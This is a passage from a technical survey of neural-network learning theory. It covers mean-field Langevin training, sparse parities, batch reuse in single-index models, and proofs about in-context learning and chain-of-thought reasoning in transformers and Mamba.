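The short proof uses $p_q$, the distribution that the noisy neurons would settle into if the network's current predictions were frozen, so that every neuron moved in a fixed landscape. Convexity implies that the gap $\mathcal L(q)-\mathcal L(q_*)$ is at most $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_q)$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The log-Sobolev inequality for $p_q$, with constant $\alpha$, implies that $\mathcal L$ falls at a rate of at least $2\alpha\lambda^2\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p_q)$. Together, these bounds imply that $\mathcal L$ falls at a rate of at least $2\alpha\lambda$ times the gap, so the gap shrinks exponentially at a rate of at least $2\alpha\lambda$.

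Convergence is exponential, but it can still take exponentially long if $\alpha$ is small. This happens when the landscape has deep valleys that trap neurons. The general lower bound on $\alpha$ shrinks exponentially in $1/\lambda$, so halving the noise level $\lambda$ squares the exponential factor in the guaranteed training time.

Chizat's *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) proved the same rate by the same technique, and each paper describes the other as independent. Chizat also showed that if the noise fades slowly enough, in proportion to $1/\log t$, training reaches the minimum of the objective that omits the entropy term. Nitanda and colleagues instead covered training in discrete steps. The bound available to them on the error from finite width grew exponentially with training time. *Convergence of Mean-field Langevin dynamics* (Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda, 2023) replaced it with a bound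 that holds uniformly over time and allows for stochastic gradients.

### Sparse parities: few examples, enormous networks

Suzuki, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied sparse parities in *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics* to show that a network can need fewer examples than a kernel method. Fast convergence alone doesn't show this. In a sparse parity problem, the input is a list of $d$ random signs and the label is the product of $k$ of them, but the learner isn't told which $k$. The problem is hard because any $k-1$ of the relevant signs carry no information about the label. A kernel method needs on the order of $d^k$ examples.

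With $n$ examples, mean-field Langevin training has a classification error of order $k^2(\log k)^2\,d/n$, up to small logarithmic factors. The number of examples needed to reach a given error therefore grows linearly with $d$, and $k$ affects only the factor multiplying $d$. With on the order of $k^6(\log k)^4d^2$ examples, the trained network makes no errors, with high probability.

The bounds on width and number of steps are both exponential in $k^2(\log k)^2d$. Even if we drop the factor in $k$ and set the constant in the exponent to 1, 100 inputs would take about $10^{43}$ neurons. Suzuki and colleagues removed one source of exponential growth by halving $\lambda$ in rounds. The forces on the neurons weaken as the loss falls, so the valleys get shallower at about the same pace as the noise. The bounds still grow exponentially with $d$ because a spread-out distribution of neurons has to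 represent the parity. They name this as the main limitation of the work. Earlier theory was no better. For $k=2$, Matus Telgarsky had obtained an error of order $d/n$ with about $d^d$ neurons and no bound on the number of steps.

The theorem is therefore about the statistical value of learned features. It doesn't make networks a sensible way to learn parities, since Gaussian elimination recovers a noiseless parity from about $d$ examples in polynomial time.

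In simulations with $k=2$, a network of 2,000 neurons was enough for up to 150 inputs, which suggests that the proof requires exponential width but the problem does not, at least for pairs. Accuracy rose above chance once $n$ passed a line proportional to $d$, and it was almost perfect above a curve proportional to $d^2$. Kernels also need about $d^2$ examples when $k=2$, so pairs are the weakest test of the claimed advantage over kernels. A run with $k=4$ would have tested it better.

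Real inputs, unlike lists of equally important random signs, vary much more in some directions than in others. *Improved Statistical and Computational Complexity of the Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Nitanda, Oko and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs with this property. If the parity depends on the directions that vary most, the network needs fewer examples and fewer neurons. Rescaling the coordinates according to the covariance of the gradient also makes the required width independent of $k$. Neither effect helps much if the parity depends on directions in which the data hardly vary.

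*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) tests how well mean-field theory accounts for feature learning by comparing a simplified mean-field model with networks trained by noisy gradient descent on sparse parities. The simplified model roughly predicts when learning starts, but it misplaces and blurs the boundary and predicts too much error beyond it. With one additional set of variables, the model matches the boundary closely. It also reproduces a range in which moderate noise reduces the number of examples needed, so noise can help learning as well as make the proofs work.

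*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) formally defines feature learning and attributes the better error rate to alignment between the trained neurons and the target's hidden directions. Feature learning in this sense may fail without noise ($\lambda=0$). LASSO, a classical method that fits a linear model with few nonzero coefficients, has the property whenever it selects the right variables, so feature learning under this definition is not unique to neural networks. This is consistent with the results for wavelet methods on Besov spaces.

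### Why using a batch twice helps

Jason Lee, Oko, Suzuki and Wu avoided the exponential width by considering a narrower class of targets. In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, the data follow a single-index model,

$$y=\sigma_*(x\cdot\theta)+\text{noise},$$

where $x$ is a standard Gaussian vector in $d$ dimensions, $\theta$ is an unknown unit vector, and $\sigma_*$ is the link function, also unknown. How hard it is to find $\theta$ depends on the expansion of $\sigma_*$ in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution. The first few are $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$. The information exponent $p$ is the lowest degree, above the constant, with a nonzero coefficient. The cubic Hermite polynomial $z^3-3z$ has $p=3$. Plain $z^3$ has $p=1$, because it equals $(z^3-3z)+3z$.

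A random starting direction in $d$ dimensions has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$ with $\theta$. On fresh data, the gradient pulls a neuron towards $\theta$ with a strength proportional to that cosine raised to the power $p-1$. For $p=3$ and $d=1000$, the pull is about one thousandth, and detecting it above the noise takes about $d^2$, or a million, examples. In general, one-pass training, which uses each example once, needs about $d^{p-1}$ examples for $p\ge2$ and $d$ for $p=1$.

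But $p$ can change if we transform the labels before fitting. Let $y=z^3-3z$ without noise. The average of $yz$ is zero, so the labels have no linear relation to the hidden projection $z$. The average of $y^3z$ is 324, so cubing the labels reduces the information exponent from 3 to 1. The generative exponent $p_*$ is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can reach, so here $p_*=1$.

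Gradient descent cubes the labels as a side effect of using the same example twice. A simplified calculation shows this with one neuron $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ that starts at $w=0$, using only the part of the squared-loss gradient that involves the label.

1. The first step, with step size $\eta$, gives $w=\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x$, a copy of the input scaled by its label.
2. On the same example, the neuron's input is now $w\cdot x=\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,\|x\|^2y$. Since $\|x\|^2$ is close to $d$, a step size of order $1/d$ makes this about $c\,y$ for some constant $c$.
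3. The second step therefore adds $\eta\,y\,\sigma'(cy)\,x$. In place of the label $y$ we now have
$$y\,\sigma'(cy)=\sigma'(0)\,y+c\,\sigma''(0)\,y^2+\tfrac{c^2}{2}\sigma'''(0)\,y^3+\cdots$$
4. Averaged over many examples, the $y$ term does nothing for the cubic Hermite target, but the $y^3$ term pulls $w$ towards $\theta$ from the start, with a strength that doesn't shrink as $d$ grows.

If the second step used a fresh example $x'$ instead, it would involve $x\cdot x'$, which is only about $\sqrt d$. The neuron's input would then be tiny and unrelated to the label of $x'$.

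Lee and colleagues proved that, for every polynomial link function, raising the label to a suitable power reduces the information exponent to at most 2, and to 1 if the polynomial is not even. Training that reuses batches then needs about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The table gives the example counts for $d=1000$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Link function | $p$ | $p_*$ | Kernel method | One-pass training | Reused batches |
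|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^3$ | 1 | 1 | $10^9$ | $10^3$ | $10^3$ |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | 1 | $10^9$ | $10^6$ | $10^3$ |
| $z^5-10z^3+15z$ | 5 | 1 | $10^{15}$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^3$ |

The values in the kernel column depend only on the polynomial's degree. With one-pass training, the lower-order terms also matter, and learning $z^3 - 3z$ takes a thousand times as many samples as learning $z^3$. Reusing batches removes this difference.

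Learning these targets will probably take more than 1,000 examples, because the constants grow exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. The full bound also has two terms, $d/\varepsilon^2$ and $1/\varepsilon^8$, where $\varepsilon$ controls the final error. At $d=1000$ the second term is larger once $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.32, so the linear dependence on $d$ describes rough learning much better than precise learning.

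The algorithm is also a modified version of ordinary training. It uses each batch for two steps, moves the weights partway back after each pair of steps, and trains the second layer only after the first is finished. The neurons in the polynomial theorem have polynomial activations with random coefficients.

Lee and colleagues used a plainer method in their simulation, training a ReLU network with 1,024 neurons on the cubic Hermite target and averaging the results over 10 runs. Gradient descent that reused one fixed set of $n$ examples for 16,384 steps reached a low test error with $n$ roughly proportional to $d$. One-pass training in batches of eight did not find even the approximate direction with sample sizes of order $d^2$. The benefit of reusing examples therefore doesn't seem to depend on the special activations or the two-step schedule, though the simulation covers only one target and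 one architecture.

### Who contributed what, and what is still expensive

Several groups share the credit for this result. Sitan Chen and Raghu Meka had already shown in 2020 that a tailored algorithm, not a neural network, can learn any single-index polynomial from about $d$ examples by transforming the labels. Yatin Dandi and colleagues had the idea that reusing a batch makes gradient descent transform the labels by itself, and they proved that for certain link functions two steps are enough to find a direction noticeably correlated with $\theta$. Alex Damian, Jason Lee and colleagues introduced the generative exponent. Luca Arnaboldi and colleagues, working independently and at the same time as Lee and colleagues, proved a similar result on finding the direction for polynomial targets.

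Lee, Oko, Suzuki and Wu added the proof that a suitable power of the label exists for every polynomial and that gradient steps can extract it. They also proved low test error, which a rough correlation with $\theta$ does not guarantee. Their theorem disproved a conjecture of Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues that stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss needs at least $d^{p/2}$ examples. A lower bound of that size, which theorists had often cited as a barrier, covers only methods that use the labels through simple correlations, and gradient descent that reuses a batch is not limited to these.

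Some link functions, none of them polynomials, stay hard under every transformation of the labels. If $p_*$ is above 2, training with reused batches needs about $d^{p_*-1}$ examples. Damian and colleagues proved a lower bound of about $d^{p_*/2}$ for polynomial-time methods that access the data only through noisy averages.

Mean-field Langevin training can work with fewer examples. In *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2025) prove that, for targets with several hidden directions, the number of examples grows almost linearly with an "effective dimension", which can be far below $d$ if the data have low-dimensional structure. The effective dimension also controls the amount of computation. For inputs without such structure and a link with $p_*=4$, a sample size near $d$ would be well below Damian's $d^2$, which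 suggests that training on so few examples takes more than polynomial time.

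## Theorems on transformers that learn from a prompt or reason in steps

Much of the early theory of in-context learning is about linear regression. Each prompt contains examples of a different linear function of $d$ inputs, and the model is a transformer with linear attention (attention without softmax normalization). The best such transformer computes one step of gradient descent on the least-squares problem in the prompt, so it needs about $d$ examples, as ordinary regression does. Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, pointed out that pretraining here has no advantage over solving the regression on the prompt directly, and they looked for a setting where pretraining helps.

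### Learning the shared directions in advance

Their tasks are single-index models with Gaussian inputs. Each task has its own direction $\beta$ and its own polynomial link function, but every $\beta$ lies in the same $r$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space, with $r$ at most about $\sqrt d$. An example would be predicting the risks of many diseases from 1,000 measurements per patient, where each risk depends on a different mix of the same eight underlying quantities.

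Any learner that sees only the prompt has to estimate all $d$ coordinates of $\beta$, which takes at least on the order of $d$ examples. A model that has learned the subspace from earlier tasks has to estimate only $r$ coordinates.

In Oko and colleagues' model, a layer of ReLU neurons first turns each input into features $\phi(x)$. A linear attention layer with a trained matrix $\Gamma$ then makes the prediction from a prompt of $N$ examples:

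$$\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,\phi(x_i)\Bigr)^{\!\top}\Gamma\,\phi(x).$$

The bracket measures how strongly each feature correlates with the labels in this particular prompt. Pretraining has two stages.

1. The neurons take one large gradient step while $\Gamma$ stays at its small random starting value. The main part of each neuron's gradient is the projection of its random starting direction onto the shared subspace. Weight decay removes the old weights, so all the neurons now point almost entirely into the subspace.
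2. The neurons get new random biases, and ridge regression on fresh tasks chooses $\Gamma$. This is a convex problem.

The first stage adapts the analysis of ordinary networks trained with one gradient step. Oko and colleagues assume that the link functions have no linear part, because otherwise the step would recover one direction instead of the whole subspace.

After pretraining, the attention layer does polynomial regression inside the subspace. It estimates each coefficient by averaging the product of the label and the corresponding polynomial over the prompt. For $r=8$ there are 495 polynomials of degree up to four, compared with about 42 billion for $d=1000$.

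Let $p$ be the information exponent and $q$ the degree of the link functions. Ignoring logarithms, the first stage needs $d^{p+1}r^p$ tasks with a total of $d^{2p+1}r$ examples. The finite prompt contributes an error of order $\sqrt{r^{4q}/N}$, which doesn't depend on $d$. But with $d=1000$, $r=8$, $p=2$ and $q=4$, pretraining needs about $6\times10^{10}$ tasks, and the prompt needs more than $8^{16}$, or about $3\times10^{14}$, examples. A kernel method that uses only the prompt needs fewer, about $d^4=10^{12}$. The proven advantage over kernels therefore begins only when $d$ is well above $r^4$, and the advantage over every prompt-only learner only when $d$ is above $r^{4q}$.

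In practice the prompts can be much shorter. Oko and colleagues trained all layers of a 12-layer, 22-million-parameter GPT-2 model together, as is standard. For $r=8$ and degree-four links, the model's error curves at $d=16$, 32 and 64 overlapped, but it needed longer prompts when $r$ rose from 2 to 8 at fixed $d$. On cubic links it needed fewer examples than a kernel method or a two-layer network trained on the prompt alone, both of which got worse as $d$ rose from 16 to 32. These results match the predicted pattern, though over a small range of dimensions.

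Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, found the same kind of benefit with quadratic functions of five variables. Such a function has 21 coefficients, but they drew their tasks from a hidden two-dimensional family. With four examples, a transformer pretrained on that family had an error of 0.078. One pretrained on all quadratics had an error of 0.67, and so did ridge regression, which needed 20 examples to match the first transformer. For much more general families of related tasks, they also proved a bound showing that, given enough pretraining tasks, the error falls with prompt length at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension of the inputs or of the family.

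### Finding the direction inside the prompt

Oko and colleagues acknowledge that a kernel method in $r$ dimensions would also need $r^{\Theta(q)}$ examples, where $\Theta(q)$ means a constant multiple of $q$. Their transformer learns features during pretraining, but within a prompt it only reweights them. Nishikawa, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning*, proved that a transformer with softmax attention can also learn features from the prompt.

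They put the attention layer first and the ReLU neurons after it. Each token contains a label as well as an input, so the labels also enter the softmax weights. With temperature $\rho$, the attention output for a query $x$ is

$$\frac{\sum_i y_i\,e^{y_i/\rho}\,e^{x_i^\top\Gamma x/\rho}}{\sum_i e^{y_i/\rho}\,e^{x_i^\top\Gamma x/\rho}} .$$

The factor $y\,e^{y/\rho}$ contains every power of the label, so it transforms the labels much as reusing a batch does in ordinary training. The other exponential is roughly $1+x_i^\top\Gamma x/\rho$, so for the cubic Hermite target, averaging over the prompt gives a constant plus a multiple of $\beta^\top\Gamma x$. One gradient step in pretraining made $\Gamma$ an approximate projection onto the shared subspace, so the second term is approximately a multiple of $\beta\cdot x$. The model thus recovers $\beta$ from the prompt without updating any weights,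 and the neurons after the attention layer need only apply the link function.

The required prompt length is now $r^{\Theta(p_*)}$, where the generative exponent $p_*$ is 1 or 2 for every polynomial. Nishikawa and colleagues tested this with a six-layer GPT-2 on the cubic Hermite target. The prompt length needed for a given error grew with the dimension $d$ as about $d^{1.13}$ to $d^{1.16}$, so doubling the dimension required about 2.2 times as many examples, compared with 8 times for a kernel method and 2.8 times for the best method limited to simple correlations with the labels.

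However, the earlier proof does not show that the error goes to zero as the prompt gets longer, according to *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025), which Suzuki co-wrote. The newer method has such a proof and lets the link function vary between tasks. It does this by retraining the neurons on each prompt, so it is no longer in-context learning in the strict sense.

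*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (October 2026) compares two models, and its results support the idea that the order of the layers matters. One model applies a fixed nonlinear feature map before attention, while the other applies attention to the raw inputs and then a learned nonlinearity. The second model starts to succeed at a prompt length of order $d$, and it then uses all the Hermite components of the target at once.

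The effect can also arise without softmax. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (Oh, Huang and Suzuki, 2025) extends the result to Mamba, a state space model. Mamba's gates control how much of each token it keeps. Here the gate is a nonlinear function of the label, so it plays the same role as the exponential above. The extension came from Suzuki's own network of collaborators, since Oh did the work as an intern at the University of Tokyo.

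| Method | Pretraining data | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method on the prompt alone | none | $d^{\Theta(q)}$ |
| Linear attention (Oko and colleagues) | $d^{\Theta(p)}$ | $r^{\Theta(q)}$ |
| Softmax attention (Nishikawa and colleagues) | $d^{\Theta(p)}$ | $r^{\Theta(p_*)}$ |
| Mamba (Oh and colleagues) | $d^{\Theta(p_*)}$ | $r^{\Theta(p_*)}$ |

The last row doesn't prove that Mamba needs less pretraining than a transformer, because these are all sufficient amounts, and a better proof might lower any of them. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, cutting the pretraining prompts from 64 examples to 16 hurt GPT-2 badly and Mamba very little. They also tested a kernel method that was given the right subspace, a control that Oko and colleagues' experiment lacked. GPT-2 and Mamba both beat it, which is good evidence that they do more with a prompt than reweight polynomials in a known subspace.

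### Training to the end, and the number of tasks

All these proofs follow the feature-learning layer for one gradient step. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context*, had earlier studied where longer training leads. They also put attention on top of a layer of neurons, but each of their tasks is a different linear combination of the same $k$ unknown features. They describe the layer as a distribution of neurons, as in mean-field theory.

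Adding an attention layer makes the loss nonconvex in that distribution, because the prediction uses the neurons' features twice, once for the examples and once for the query. Kim and Suzuki proved that every local minimum is still a global minimum. The other points where the gradient vanishes are saddles, from which some direction lowers the loss, and training almost always avoids them. At a global minimum, the model predicts every new combination of the shared features exactly. For a task outside the features' span, it can do no better than the nearest combination. The theorem assumes infinitely many neurons, infinitely long prompts and an attention layer that is always at its optimum, so it doesn't bound the amount of data needed.

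Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, do bound it, but they assume that training has found the best fit. Their tasks are random functions of smoothness $\alpha$ in a Besov space, and the model computes $N$ features with a deep network before a linear attention layer. For prompts of length $n$ and $T$ pretraining tasks, the squared error is, up to logarithms, at most of order

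$$N^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac Nn+\frac{N^2}{T}.$$

The first two terms are the approximation and estimation errors from Suzuki's theorem on ReLU networks, with the prompt as the training set. The third comes from learning the features and the attention matrix from $T$ tasks. As before, $N=n^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$ balances the first two and gives the minimax rate $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, provided that $T$ is at least about $nN$. For example, with $d=1$, $\alpha=1$ and prompts of 1,000 examples, that means 10 features and at least about 10,000 tasks. Kim and colleagues also prove that when the features are hard to learn, no method can reach the best rate with too few tasks.

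Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, showed that a much smaller transformer is enough. It fits a polynomial to the examples near the query by gradient descent and needs only about $\log n$ parameters, compared with about $n^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$ for Kim and colleagues' transformer. For $d=\alpha=1$, the number of tasks grows roughly as $n^{2/3}$ instead of $n^{4/3}$. But the targets are equally smooth everywhere, which makes them easier than general Besov functions.

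### When varied data favours a general rule

A transformer can also fit its training prompts with a rule that fails on other prompts. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this with a copying task. Each sequence consists of $\ell$ filler tokens, a trigger token, an output token, $\ell$ more filler tokens and the trigger again. The model then has to repeat the output token. It can do this by copying the token that followed the first trigger, a mechanism known as an induction head, or by using position alone. If $\ell=3$, for example, the second trigger is always at position 9 and the answer is always at position 5. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but the positional one fails when the two stretches of filler differ in length.

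Let $\pi_\ell$ be the share of training sequences with filler length $\ell$. One gradient step on the attention weights stores a separate positional link for each length, with strength proportional to $\pi_\ell/\ell$. It also stores the induction rule, which is the same for all lengths, so its strength is the sum of these terms. The result depends on the ratio

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell \pi_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell \pi_\ell/\ell}.$$

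$R$ is 1 with a single length and about 0.27 with lengths 3 to 8 in equal shares. Kawata and colleagues proved that the model learns the general rule if $R$ is below a threshold of order one over the number of different triggers, because the strength of the induction rule is divided among the triggers. Longer sequences also lower $R$, but they take more computation to process. The mix that meets the condition with the least computation makes the share of each length proportional to the length, up to a maximum length equal to the number of triggers.

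The proof uses one attention layer and gives each token the identity of the previous token, which a real transformer would need another layer to work out. In a three-layer transformer trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer, more varied lengths again favoured the general rule, though the change was less sharp.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a similar role for diversity when they trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of random processes. The model memorized the processes when there were few of them and learned a general rule when there were many. With an intermediate number, it learned the general rule first and later switched to memorization, which happens too late to be captured by an analysis of the first gradient steps.

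### Parity, search and reasoning in steps

Kim and Suzuki returned to sparse parities in their ICLR 2025 paper, *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. With chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

Kim and Suzuki proved that gradient methods of finite precision need a very large number of steps to learn the product of an unknown subset of input signs if they see only the final label. Suppose a transformer sees 64 random signs and the label is the product of an unknown eight of them. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose the eight, and any two of the resulting products are uncorrelated. A fixed function's squared correlation with the label, averaged over all the choices, is therefore at most one part in 4.4 billion. The gradient is built from such correlations, so it is almost the same whichever eight signs matter, and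 rounding errors hide the difference.

The task becomes easy if training also supervises the intermediate results. The model can multiply the eight signs in pairs, then the four results in pairs, and then the last two. At each of the seven steps, it chooses among roughly 2,000 pairs, and the right pair is clearly distinguishable in the gradient. One gradient update is enough with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier results at every step of training. Without it, an early mistake spoils every later step, but Kim and Suzuki proved that learning is still efficient if the model uses extra data to check its own intermediate steps.

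The intermediate labels reveal which signs belong together, which is most of what made the problem hard. The theorem explains why worked solutions are such good training data, but producing that data requires someone who knows how to write the solutions.

*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Kim, Wu, Lee and Suzuki (ICML 2025), studies a model that has to find the useful steps itself. It treats reasoning as a random walk in which easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect states within dense clusters, and hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, are rare links between clusters. If the model has a 1/1000 chance of leaving a cluster at each step, it takes about 1,000 steps to leave.

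Kim and colleagues proved that rewarding rare links during search shortens the expected time to reach other clusters. Reinforcement learning can then train the model to take those links more often, and distillation can pass a compressed map of the clusters to a smaller model. They also proved a limit on what a model can achieve with only local information about the graph of states. The weak point is the assumption that rare steps are the valuable ones. Many of a real language model's improbable steps are mistakes, so a real search also needs a reliable way to check them.

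### How far the proofs are from practice

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (January 2026), Im, Oh and colleagues listed Kim and Suzuki's 2024 paper among studies with "adjusted training strategies far from practice". They also noted that related work on feature learning replaces language with abstractions such as Gaussian inputs and single-index targets.

The description is fair, since nobody trains a language model by taking one huge step on one layer and then solving a regression for the next. But Oko, Nishikawa, Kawata and their co-authors all also trained more standard transformers and saw the predicted trends, so the effects probably don't depend on the odd training schedules. The complaint about data is harder to answer, because the experiments use artificial tasks with the assumed structure built in. They don't show that the tasks people give a language model share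 a low-dimensional subspace.

Im and colleagues analyse training on natural text, with all the weights trained at once. Their model has attention layers but no layers of neurons between them, and their theorem covers only the start of training. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, it holds while the number of steps times the learning rate is at most about 0.02. They found that the predicted weights still matched the trained ones well beyond that point, but the general rule that vanishes in Gibson and colleagues' work is a reason not to assume this will always happen.

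Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, argue that earlier studies, including those on single-index models, do not fully explain how the task shapes learning step by step. They follow training until the error is close to zero, for a much broader class of functions than polynomials of one projection. But they assume that every input is one of $K$ fixed vectors and that the prompt has around $K^3$ examples, enough to contain many copies of each vector. The model then only has to learn to look up the examples that match the query, which is much easier than finding a hidden direction.
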